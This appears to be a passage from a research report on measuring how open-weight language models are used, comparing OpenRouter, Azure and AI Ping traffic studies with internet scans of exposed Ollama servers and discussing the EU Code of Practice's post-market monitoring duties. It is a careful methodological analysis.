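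Developers could learn something about people who wait for the weights by studying what happens on release day. Mistral could compare customers it had warned about misuse during the preview with similar customers it had not warned. If the warned customers left much more often once they could download the weights, this would be evidence of displacement. The comparison would miss anyone who never opened an account, but it would use records Mistral already holds. According to the text, it would have to start within a few weeks of the release.

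### What the EU's Code of Practice expects

Mistral has agreed to monitor its models after release. It signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Publishing the weights of such a model does not exempt it.

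Large 4 probably falls into this category. According to The Tribune, Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Stanciuc reports that the training took two months. Each chip can carry out about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so at full speed the chips could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in two months. No training run reaches full speed, but this one would have stayed under the threshold only if it ran at less than about a fifth of full speed, which would be unusually inefficient.

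The Code's measure on post-market monitoring calls for signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, behavior and effects. They use this to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether they need to update the model report they give the EU's AI Office. The monitoring must cover any of their own products based on the model. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, setting up channels for reporting incidents, and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model, but it doesn't call for developers to track every copy.

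Signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, publishing the weights is one way to provide access, so an open-weight developer may have less to do here than a closed one.

First-party data can satisfy part of the measure. Mistral's API logs are an obvious source for monitoring its own products. They are relevant from the first day of the preview, because the Act counts offering a model through an API as placing it on the market, even before its weights are public.

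Those logs would not be enough on their own once the weights are out. The measure calls for monitoring suited to judging a model's systemic risks, and some of the most serious, such as a large cyberattack, could come from people who run the model on their own servers. To learn about such misuse, Mistral would have to look outside its API, in malware that security companies have analysed or incidents that victims have reported. Other hosts would also hold useful records, but a developer's signature on the Code doesn't oblige a separate company to share them. Mistral could ask for incident reports in its licence, at least from companies that sell access to the model.

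## OpenRouter, Azure and AI Ping: three samples of hosted traffic

A developer's logs cover only requests to its own API. To see how people use many developers' models across many hosts, researchers have published data from companies that handle this wider traffic. The data come from OpenRouter, Microsoft's Azure cloud, and AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests to them. The results differ on basic questions, such as how much traffic goes to open-weight models and what people use those models for. Much of the difference arises because the services have different customers and the researchers counted different things.

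### What the OpenRouter study counted

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mainly from the thirteen months to the end of November 2025. Three of its five authors work at OpenRouter, and two work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The dataset contained only metadata: which model and host handled a request, when, how many tokens went in and out, how long the answer took, and whether the model called a tool.

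Closed models handled most of the tokens, but the share handled by open-weight models rose to about a third by late 2025. These gains lasted beyond the first weeks after each major release, which suggests that customers were using the models regularly as well as trying them out. The table gives the totals for the ten largest developers of open-weight models.

| Developer | Country | Tokens on OpenRouter, November 2024 to November 2025 (trillions) |
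|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 14.37 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 5.59 |
| Meta (Llama) | United States | 3.96 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1.65 |
| MiniMax | China | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.18 |
| TNGTech | Germany | 1.13 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 0.92 |
| Google | United States | 0.82 |

These figures add up to 33.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek accounts for 43% of them. OpenAI's figure appears to cover only gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025, so those tokens would have accumulated in less than four months. Hosts don't have to report gpt-oss usage to OpenAI, but OpenAI can see this public figure.

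Chinese open-weight models have a larger lead in total tokens than in weekly averages. They averaged 13.0% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over the year, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries. In the table, however, the five Chinese developers have 23.3 trillion tokens and the other five have 10.5 trillion. This is partly because a weekly average counts a quiet week in late 2024, when the Chinese share was as low as 1.2%, as much as a busy week a year later.

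The ranking also goes out of date quickly. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of all open-weight tokens. A year later, no single model accounted for more than about a quarter. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's traffic roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, so the 2025 table is a poor guide to the current order.

Measuring use in tokens gives more weight to tasks with long prompts. Programming requests on OpenRouter often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, because customers send large pieces of code with them. Suppose a host receives 100 programming requests of 20,000 tokens each and 900 chat messages of 2,000 tokens each. Programming is then 53% of the tokens but only 10% of the requests. Token shares therefore don't measure how many people use a model for programming, or how many might be misusing it.

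### How OpenRouter labelled the prompts

The researchers used OpenRouter's automated labels to study what people were doing. OpenRouter takes a random sample of about 0.25% of requests and sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google text classifier, which returns a topic, such as computer programming or role-playing games, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers dropped labels that scored below 0.5 and sorted the rest into broad categories. They left prompts that fit no category out of most of their analysis. Consistent labels exist only from May 2025.

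The sample's small size is its least serious problem. If OpenRouter handled a billion requests, a 0.25% sample would contain 2.5 million, enough to measure the share of a category that makes up half of all requests to within a tenth of a percentage point. The sample is too small only for studying rare events. For example, a kind of abuse that occurs once in a million requests would appear about 1,000 times in the full traffic but only two or three times in the sample.

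The limit of 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English, matters more. The average prompt on OpenRouter has grown to more than 6,000 tokens, so the classifier processes about 4% of an average prompt and just over 1% of a 20,000-token programming prompt. In many apps, a prompt opens with the app builder's instructions, such as a description of the character the model should play. If OpenRouter classifies those instructions, the label describes the app better than it describes the user's request. A request for help with a tax return in a companion app would count as roleplay, and so would a harmful request hidden inside a story.

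Dropping uncertain labels can inflate the shares of categories that are easy to recognise. If the classifier can't label 30% of tokens and none of those are roleplay, then roleplay that makes up 52% of labelled tokens makes up about 36% of all tokens.

It is unclear whose prompts OpenRouter labels. The PDF of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues describes an opt-in scheme, in which customers get a discount for sharing data for analysis. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the discount at 1%. Such a scheme would attract customers who care about price and lose those with confidential work or something to hide. But the web version of the study does not mention consent in its account of the labelling, and describes a random sample of all prompts. OpenRouter's documentation also provides for anonymous labelling of a small sample from customers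 who have not opted in to wider use of their data. Sampling all customers would remove the bias, but if OpenRouter samples only those who opted in, the study's findings on roleplay and programming describe only those customers.

The researchers inferred location from billing details. By this measure, Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% over the period, while English accounted for 83% of tokens. These figures are compatible if many Asian developers write their prompts in English, or if Asian companies sell English-language apps to people elsewhere. For example, a company in Singapore that runs a chat app for Americans counts as Asian demand. Billing data is therefore a better guide to who pays than to where the users are, and it misses people who use somebody else's account.

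The choice of categories is the biggest limitation for research on misuse. Google's classifier sorts text by topic, and harmful and harmless requests can share a topic. A request for malware and a request for a spreadsheet macro would both probably count as programming. Even if every prompt were labeled correctly, the labels could not be used to calculate a rate of abuse.

### Roleplay at 52% and at 15%

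Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, which includes storytelling and conversations with fictional characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens. Programming came second with 15% to 20%. Demirer and colleagues, who collected their data from OpenRouter's public pages, put roleplay at about 15% of tokens and programming at nearly 50%.

The 52% and 15% figures for roleplay differ mostly because they are shares of different totals. Demirer and colleagues counted all models, including closed ones such as Anthropic's Claude, for which programming and technology make up more than 80% of use. If open-weight models have 30% of all tokens and 52% of that is roleplay, roleplay on open-weight models is about 16% of all tokens, which seems to match the 15%.

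The match is misleading, because people also use closed models for roleplay. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, closed models handled 42% of roleplay tokens in late 2025. The 16% would then cover only the other 58% of roleplay tokens, and total roleplay would make up about 27% of all tokens, nearly twice the share Demirer and colleagues report.

The two teams may have defined roleplay differently. In the PDF of the OpenRouter study, roleplay includes role-playing games, adult content and several kinds of creative dialogue. Role-playing games alone make up nearly 60% of the category's 27% share, or about 16%. The figures would therefore agree if Demirer and colleagues' category covers little more than role-playing games, though this could be a coincidence. The web version of the OpenRouter study lists adult content as a separate category, so the study's definition of roleplay is unclear.

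Timing probably matters too. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over half by the end of the year, so the share of other uses must have fallen. A roleplay figure covering the months since May would be higher than one for November alone.

If roleplay accounts for 15% of tokens, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, and open-weight models handled 58% of those roleplay tokens, roleplay would be between a quarter and a third of open-weight tokens instead of half. Roleplay is a major use of open-weight models on OpenRouter either way, but the claim that it is most of their use depends on the broader definition.

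Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models do well in roleplay partly because their content filters are often looser. If people left closed models because of the filters, that would be a form of displacement. But price could explain the same pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that roleplay customers mostly choose models well below the best available, and open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability. Closed models also kept 42% of roleplay, so their filters can't have driven everyone away. Metadata doesn't show why a customer picked a model. Researchers could separate the two motives by comparing cheap closed models with open-weight models at the same price, or by looking at what happened to roleplay traffic after the developer of a closed model changed its filters.

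### OpenRouter's share of the market

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the inference market. They first worked out how much OpenRouter's customers spent by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. This gave $49 million for fourteen weeks in the summer of 2025, or about $182 million a year. They then compared OpenRouter with three outside figures.

| Outside figure | Size | OpenRouter's equivalent | OpenRouter's share |
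|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that Google says it processed, May to June 2025 | 1,460 trillion | 6.2 trillion | 0.43% |
| OpenAI's estimated API revenue, May to June 2025 | $0.3 billion | $1 million | 0.30% |
| Menlo Ventures' estimate of the market, January to June 2025 | $8.6 billion | $91 million | 1.06% |

The headline figure is close to the top of this range. Nagle and Yue prefer the estimate from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, because it concerns spending on model APIs specifically and draws on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, but that gives it no obvious reason to overstate or understate the size of the whole market.

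The other two comparisons probably make OpenRouter look too small. Google's count covers more than API use. OpenAI's API revenue is a guess, set at 20% of the company's estimated total revenue. Customers who want only OpenAI's models also have little reason to use an aggregator.

The Menlo comparison has a different weakness. Nagle and Yue treat Menlo's figure as customers' total spending over six months. Demirer and colleagues cite the same report as showing a rise from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, which sounds like a yearly rate. If so, OpenRouter's $182 million would be about 2% of the market.

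Extending the estimate to all of 2025 adds uncertainty. Nagle and Yue assume exponential growth and get a market of $35.1 billion, which makes OpenRouter's $182 million a 0.5% share. Their linear model gives a market of $21.2 billion and a share of 0.9%. OpenRouter's share was therefore probably between 0.3% and 2%, and "about 1%" is a fair summary but too rough for precise calculations.

OpenRouter's market share is also mostly a measure of spending. Open-weight models had about a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter but only 4% of the revenue, because they are cheap. OpenRouter could therefore handle 1% of the market's spending but a much larger or smaller share of the market's open-weight tokens.

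### A "representative lens"?

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on how people use language models, citing its more than 300 models, over 60 hosts, millions of users, and the more than half of its usage that comes from outside the United States. This size and variety don't make OpenRouter representative, because a service that offers many models can still attract mostly one kind of user.

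The data has large omissions. In their section on limitations, the researchers say it leaves out enterprise use, local deployments and companies' internal systems, and they warn that small models in particular often run where no API provider can count them. Demirer and colleagues are more cautious about the same platform. They describe its main customers as app developers, which are disproportionately young companies and start-ups, and say the mix of uses probably doesn't reflect the wider economy.

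Nagle and Yue's argument that OpenRouter's customers lean towards open-weight models is convincing for customers who pay for hosted models. If people who chose a service for its variety still send 80% of their tokens to closed models, people who never looked for alternatives probably send a larger share. The argument is weaker when local use is included. OpenRouter's data omit both local users of open-weight models and organisations that buy closed models directly, but Nagle and Yue don't show that these omissions cancel out. A bank, for example, might use an open-weight model on its own servers far more than a closed model it pays to access, or far less. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear for hosted and local use combined.

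OpenRouter's customers also react strongly to special offers. In late August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a closed programming model, and made it free for a time. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in open-weight models' share over the following months to the popularity of xAI's models. Aubakirova and colleagues saw xAI's traffic change from almost entirely programming to a wider mix in late November, when free access through some consumer apps brought in new users. Companies with yearly contracts are unlikely to have changed models because of either offer.

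A few big customers could have a similar effect. If one popular companion app moved to another host, roleplay traffic on OpenRouter would fall even if nobody stopped using the app. The 100 trillion tokens make the study look more precise than it is, because tokens from the same app are not independent. The number of customers who produced most of the roleplay would be more informative than the number of tokens.

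By default, OpenRouter spreads requests for a model among its hosts and favours the cheaper ones, so a price change can move a customer's requests to another host without the customer deciding or noticing. This weakens the evidence that customers left DeepSeek's own API in 2025 because they were unhappy with it, which also came from OpenRouter. Shifts in traffic between hosts are also poor evidence of displacement, unless researchers can separate customers who chose a particular host from those who let OpenRouter choose.

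### Three estimates from one platform

Even studies of OpenRouter alone don't agree on how much of its traffic went to open-weight models.

| Study | Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 21% on average, between 15% and 30% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | 27% on average, about a third by late 2025 |
| Demirer and colleagues | January to December 2025 | 25% in January, 45% in August, 25% in December |

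The different periods explain only part of this difference. August falls within Nagle and Yue's period, yet their weekly share never rises above about 30%, while Demirer and colleagues report 45% for that month. Demirer and colleagues also contradict their August figure in their introduction, where they write that the share stayed below 30%.

Nagle and Yue's choice of models probably lowers their estimate of open-weight use. They exclude fine-tuned models because they consider them custom products outside the standard market. Developers can publish modified versions of open-weight models but not of closed ones, so this exclusion mostly removes open-weight use. Their main analyses also include only models that they could match to at least one other source, such as a set of test scores. This leaves out many niche models on OpenRouter that no major testing service has scored. Most of these have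 little traffic, so their exclusion should matter less than that of the fine-tuned models.

Free use could raise or lower the open-weight share, because some hosts offer open-weight models for free and xAI did the same with a closed model. Demirer and colleagues exclude free requests from some of their calculations.

For most of 2025, open-weight models probably processed between a fifth and a third of OpenRouter's tokens, perhaps with a higher peak in late summer. Their share of revenue was far smaller. In the week of 14 September 2025, the ten largest developers' closed models brought in about $4.2 million and their open-weight models $142,000.

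### Azure's corporate customers

Demirer and colleagues also had data from Azure, which two of the paper's four authors could access as Microsoft employees. Azure's model catalogue, AI Foundry, processed 100 trillion tokens in one quarter. The researchers date this to the second quarter of 2025, citing an Azure blog post. The figure may be for a neighbouring quarter, because Microsoft's financial year starts in July and its quarters are numbered differently from calendar quarters.

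OpenRouter took most of 2025 to reach the same total. Nagle and Yue give a figure of 6.2 trillion tokens for Google's models on the platform in May and June. Demirer and colleagues' data suggests that those models had about 40% of OpenRouter's traffic at the time. If so, OpenRouter handled roughly 15 trillion tokens in those two months, a rate of 23 trillion a quarter, and Azure's traffic was about four times as large.

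The Azure sample covers July 2023 to June 2025 and includes each firm's industry and daily token use by model. It covers only some of Azure's customers and models, so it isn't a full record of the 100 trillion tokens. These customers are probably older and larger companies than OpenRouter's.

OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure during that period, although Azure also offered open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and others. Azure usage alone is weak evidence of how much interest businesses had in open-weight models, because Azure was the large cloud with a special arrangement to serve OpenAI's models. Companies that wanted those models had a reason to choose Azure, while those that preferred Llama could rent it from almost any provider.

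Azure's customers also change models less readily. In mid-2023 more than three quarters of firms used a single model in a given month, and two years later slightly more than half still did. Most firms that used several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. On OpenRouter, none of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed in February. When a good open-weight model comes out, its share can jump on OpenRouter within weeks, while most large companies keep using the models they already use.

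On both OpenRouter and Azure, most tokens went to models well below the best available, which suggests that many customers find a cheaper model good enough. This finding is more believable because the two platforms have such different customers. Their data on what people do with the models can't be compared, because OpenRouter's public data sorts prompts by topic while the Azure data sorts customers by industry.

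### AI Ping's Chinese hosts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is based on requests that passed through AI Ping in the last three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work for QingCheng.AI, the company behind AI Ping, which they declare as a possible conflict of interest. They warn against reading their figures as global market shares.

The study covers only open-weight models, and the ones it names (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax) are Chinese. About 89% of requests came from China, including 46% from Beijing, although the recorded location may be where a request entered the network rather than where the user was.

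The researchers show sixteen groups of models, which they call families. The largest family received 32.0% of the requests shown, and the top five received 87.4%. The researchers calculate exp(−Σ s ln s), where s is each family's share, and get 6.55, which means the requests are about as concentrated as they would be across six or seven equally popular families.

OpenRouter's figures are not directly comparable with AI Ping's, though they look similar. On OpenRouter, the five largest developers in the table near the start of this section have 84% of the ten developers' tokens. Li and colleagues count requests instead, and their groups are mostly individual versions of models, so one developer can appear several times. Their largest group, which combines DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and their second largest, DeepSeek's V3.2, together have 57% of the requests, so DeepSeek is more dominant on AI Ping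 than on OpenRouter. Li and colleagues do not name Meta, Mistral or OpenAI, which are three of OpenRouter's top five developers.

AI Ping's customers also seem to keep older models longer. Qwen2.5-72B still had noticeable traffic after Alibaba released several newer models. Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep a version once they have tested it in their own software. Keeping older models is closer to what Azure's customers do than to the rapid turnover on OpenRouter.

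Pooling data from different hosts takes more than adding up tokens for models with the same name. Li and colleagues point out that a host may have compressed a model, fine-tuned it or added its own safety filters without changing the name. If a harmful request fails on one host and succeeds on another, the cause may be these changes rather than differences between the hosts' customers.

### What do people use DeepSeek for?

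Whether a safety researcher studies DeepSeek's models mainly as companions or mainly as tools for work would probably depend on which service's data they have. On OpenRouter, roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens in 2025, and only a small part went to programming or science. On AI Ping, the largest uses were what Li and colleagues call knowledge translation and technology development. The researcher would probably start with emotional dependence and sexual content if they had only the OpenRouter data, but with errors in technical work if they had only the AI Ping data.

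Both answers could be right, because the two services have different customers. OpenRouter serves many small app developers around the world, some of whom build companion apps on cheap models. AI Ping's traffic is mostly Chinese and busiest during working hours, peaking at about three or four in the afternoon, which fits office work and automated business software.

OpenRouter takes its labels from Google's list of topics, while AI Ping uses its own categories, which include creative writing and a combined group for education and entertainment. AI Ping may put some conversations that OpenRouter would label roleplay into those groups. Both services label only part of their traffic. Researchers could find out how much of the gap is real by running the same classifier on a sample of prompts from each service and counting both requests and tokens.

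Estimating how much of DeepSeek's total use is roleplay also requires knowing how much each group of customers contributes to that total. Suppose roleplay is 67% of DeepSeek's use among customers like OpenRouter's and 10% among customers like AI Ping's, and that these two groups make up all its use. If customers like OpenRouter's account for a tenth of the total, roleplay is about 16% of it. If they account for half, it is about 39%. Of these figures, only the 67% resembles a published one. Knowing each group's actual share would improve the estimate more than another trillion tokens of data from either service.

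## Exposed Ollama servers: a partial measurement of self-hosted use

OpenRouter, Azure and AI Ping have records of their customers' requests because those requests pass through them. Someone who runs a model at home creates no such record. But some self-hosted servers are visible from outside because their owners connected them to the internet without a password, often by accident. Security researchers have counted these servers and listed the models on them, mostly by searching for one program, Ollama.

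### How a private server becomes countable

Ollama is a free, open-source program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own hardware. It also acts as a server, so other programs, such as a code editor or a chat window, can send it prompts. By default, it listens only at "localhost", a network address that other machines cannot reach. A scan of the internet therefore cannot detect a default installation, such as one on a student's laptop.

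Changing one setting makes Ollama accept outside connections as well as local ones. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as using a model on their desktop computer from their phone. If no router or firewall blocks the connection, the server answers anyone on the internet. Ollama's interface has no built-in login and gives any visitor a list of the installed models.

Researchers disagree about how much of this exposure is deliberate. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollama as open to the internet by default, while SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes it as private by default. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains both descriptions. The ordinary installation is private, but the official version for Docker, a tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine, accepts outside connections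 when people follow the standard instructions. Someone can therefore expose a rented server without meaning to.

To count exposed servers, a scanner tries to connect to each of the roughly four billion addresses in IPv4, the older and more common internet address system. It then requests a list of models from each Ollama server that responds.

### 175,108 hosts in 293 days

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that continuously maps the internet, ran one of the largest scans of exposed Ollama servers. Over 293 days, mostly in 2025, they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries and recorded 7.23 million observations of them. An observation means only that a scan found the host, so an unused server can produce as many observations as a busy one.

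Most of the hosts were reachable only intermittently, and about 36% appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, or roughly 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS attributes most of the "activity" to these hosts, but the observations measure whether a host was reachable, not whether it was answering prompts.

The scan also gives some idea of where people self-host. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, 32% were on the networks of the biggest cloud companies and 32% were on telecom and residential networks. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of its hosts. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five networks with the most observations all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Many exposed servers therefore run on rented machines.

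### Why the counts range from 1,139 to 320,102

Other researchers have published very different totals. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama servers through FOFA, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, among 320,102 services running 15 software frameworks. In September 2025, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reported 1,139 using Shodan, a similar search engine. The same month, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported about 10,600 from a single day's data. In April 2026, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), a post on the security newsletter Insecure Stack, reported over 25,000 from Shodan.

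| Source | Period | What the count covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Addresses that answered a daily scan | 13,254 on an average day; 152,137 over the year |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in FOFA | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | All hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan entries on Ollama's default port | 1,139 |
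| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Hosts on any port, minus likely decoys | 10,600 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan entries with the product label "Ollama" | Over 25,000 |

The counts differ most by whether they cover a day or a year. Xu and colleagues found that half of the addresses in their data were active for five days or fewer, and 26.4% for only one, so the total for the year was more than nine times the number reachable on the last day. A yearly count may also include the same home computer several times, because an internet provider may change its address. SentinelLABS's total is also cumulative. SentinelLABS made 7.23 million observations, an average of about 24,700 a day, so it cannot have seen more than that many hosts on an average day.

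Hou and colleagues' total is also high because it includes entries that did not respond. When they contacted all 155,423 Ollama entries in FOFA, only 22,831 (14.7%) answered. Their figure of 320,102 is an even less accurate count of self-hosted language models because it includes other software. Open WebUI is a chat page that people often install with Ollama, so the same machine can appear twice. Jupyter Notebook is a general programming tool that need not involve a language model.

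Unless the number of servers soared in the two months after February 2026, nearly all of the 22-fold increase in Shodan's figures came from changes in what the searches could find. Xu and colleagues, who scanned daily using one method throughout, found a 40% increase, from about 11,500 servers in July 2025 to 16,059 in February 2026. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* argues that better indexing alone cannot explain the 22-fold increase, and it describes its query as the same one Cisco used. But Cisco searched for the word "Ollama" on the program's default port, while the later search used Shodan's own label for the product.

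Counts of exposed servers also depend on which ports are checked and whether decoys are removed. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's default port, while Censys checks every port and found over a quarter of its servers on others. Censys also found that many apparent Ollama servers on Amazon's network were probably honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract and study attackers. These machines seemed to run dozens of unrelated services at once. Removing them cut Censys' count from 21,100 to 10,600. SentinelLABS does not report removing decoys, so its total may include many of them.

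Between 10,000 and 25,000 exposed Ollama servers seem to have been reachable on a typical day in 2025 and early 2026. This fits with The Stack's *10,000 Ollama servers publicly exposed*, which reports that the security company Trend Micro counted more than 10,000 in the first half of 2025. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that a flaw in Ollama probably affects over 300,000 servers, but this is more than ten times what the daily scans found.

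### How many of these servers does anyone use?

Fewer servers answer prompts than respond to a scan. Censys sent two harmless questions to the models listed on each of the 10,600 servers it found, and about 1,500 servers (14%) answered at least one. Cisco got answers from 214 of the 1,139 servers it found (19%).

Hou and colleagues report a far lower figure, with only about 300 servers, or 0.19% of the Ollama entries, responding to requests to generate text. But almost exactly the same number responded to requests to download a model, and to requests to delete one. About 300 servers may have been returning a success message to any request, as a decoy might, so 0.19% is a doubtful estimate of the share that would answer a real user.

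*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* comes closest to measuring use. It sampled 254 servers in nine EU countries, and at each check, day or night, between 8% and 12% had a model loaded in memory. Ollama normally unloads a model after five minutes without a request, so somebody had probably used most of those servers very recently. The checks don't show how many tokens the servers processed, or whether the user was the owner.

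Outsiders may often have installed some of the models listed on an open Ollama server, because visitors can install models as well as run them, and whatever they install appears in the list. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, and that 4,209 of them (54.8%) had signs of access by outsiders. Rapid7 found marker entries on 3,091 servers. Some of these entries contained the server's own address, which looks like the work of automated programs keeping track of servers they have found. Another sign, on 1,817 servers, was a model loaded from a bare numerical address.

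These signs show that strangers changed the servers, but not that they used them to generate text. A stranger who only sends prompts to an installed model would not change the list, so Rapid7's method could also miss servers that outsiders use heavily.

A stranger's use of an exposed server is not quite hosted use or self-hosting, because the person sending the prompts doesn't control the machine and no company is providing a service. The owner could log the requests, but an owner who doesn't know the server is open has little reason to check the log. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) notes that people already abuse companies' open chatbots to get free access to models without having the requests logged to their own accounts. Someone banned from a hosted service could keep using models in the same way, without needing an expensive computer. The scans show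 that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

### An unusual sample of self-hosted servers

Internet scans miss every Ollama installation that still has its private default setting, every company server behind a firewall, and every computer that is offline. Organisations that self-host to protect private data, and criminals who moved to self-hosting to avoid notice, would normally close their servers to outsiders. So the scans are more likely to find people who were experimenting, in a hurry, or unaware of the risk.

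The choice of software also affects the sample. Organisations that serve a large model to many users at once often choose vLLM, which is designed for heavy traffic. Hou and colleagues found only 6,077 vLLM services in FOFA, compared with 155,423 for Ollama, but a single vLLM server could handle more requests than hundreds of laptops. Xu and colleagues warn that their Ollama results don't carry over to vLLM and similar programs, because these differ in default settings and in how people install them.

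A different search method would find different owners. Intruder, a security company, chose its targets by looking for names beginning with "ai" or "llm" in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. This favours organisations that give their servers domain names. About 96% of the Ollama entries in Hou and colleagues' data had no domain name, so a search like Intruder's would probably miss most of them.

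No scan, however large, can measure what fraction of self-hosted servers are exposed. Ten thousand exposed servers could be one in fifty of all Ollama servers or one in five thousand.

### Which models people install

The most common model families on the servers that SentinelLABS found were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order. The ranking was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations, or days on which each host appeared. The most common families therefore seem to be similar on servers that appeared only briefly in the data and on long-running ones.

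Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts, and models with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion were nearly as common. Most were also compressed, which lowers quality somewhat. Formats with about 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter made up 72% of those SentinelLABS observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. One server in Hou and colleagues' data had a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that took up 4.9 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary gaming PC. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up about 16 gigabytes.

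Censys found much the same among models that were running, not merely installed. About 87% took up less than 10 gigabytes, and about 1% took up more than 50.

This ranking differs from OpenRouter's, where DeepSeek had by far the most tokens among developers of open-weight models and Google came tenth. Hardware explains part of the difference, because DeepSeek's best-known models are far too big for a home computer, while Google publishes Gemma in sizes that fit on one.

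OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, while SentinelLABS ranked them by the number of servers that had them installed. In the SentinelLABS ranking, a Llama model that someone downloaded in 2024 and forgot counts as much as one that runs all day. Servers on home and telecom networks had more models installed than other servers but were less often running one, which suggests that people collect models and use them only occasionally.

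DeepSeek may also be more common on these servers than the ranking suggests. The small versions of its R1 model are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. Ollama's "family" label generally gives the original design, so a small R1 model can count as Llama or Qwen2. When Censys prompted servers about their instructions, at least an eighth of the responses named the model as DeepSeek-R1. This evidence is rough, because models sometimes output the wrong name and only servers that responded are included, but it is enough to doubt that DeepSeek was rare.

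Outsiders may also have changed which models appear on the lists. In the April 2026 sample of EU servers, the second most common model was SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is small even for a home computer. The scan does not show who installed it. Owners may have chosen it because it runs on almost any hardware, or outsiders may have chosen it as a quick download to test whether a server works.

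### Servers with the safeguards switched off

SentinelLABS found that at least 201 of the 175,108 hosts (about 0.11%) used standard "uncensored" templates in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's message. These templates explicitly removed the model's safety guardrails.

The true number is probably higher. SentinelLABS could count only instructions that were visible from outside, and it looked for standard wording. Owners can also remove safeguards without such an instruction by installing a model fine-tuned to refuse less. Hou and colleagues saw numerous Ollama servers with "uncensored" in a model's name but did not publish a count. The 0.11% is also a share of all hosts, including those whose instructions SentinelLABS could not see, so it isn't the rate among the servers it could check.

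Even an accurate count would describe how people set up their servers, not how they used them. A novelist may want a model that won't refuse to write a murder scene, and a security tester may want one that won't refuse to explain malware. Conversely, a server with no special instructions can still produce harmful text if the user gets around the model's training. The owner may not have written the instructions, since a visitor to an open server can create a new model on it with any system prompt.

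SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, a model's ability to operate other software. The models installed on these hosts support tools, but the owners may not have connected any.

### Small models and what downloads can add

OpenRouter's study of its own traffic found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, objects in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that such models are designed to run on ordinary computers, where OpenRouter cannot count them. People may be using them widely for tasks such as translation on a phone or summarising private files.

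The scans support the first part of this argument. The three most common model sizes on exposed Ollama servers are all below 15 billion parameters. But the scans don't show that the decline on OpenRouter is misleading about small models in general. People might have moved their small models from hosted services to their own machines, so total use could be steady or rising. They might equally have switched to larger models on hosted services and kept using the same few small models at home. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to track the use of small models on private machines over time, but a list of installed models doesn't measure use.

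Mozilla.ai presents its own platform as a partial answer. The platform can record requests that developers send to local models through its software. These records could provide token counts, which the scans lack, but only for developers who opt in. The platform also gives Mozilla.ai a commercial reason to emphasise what other data leave out.

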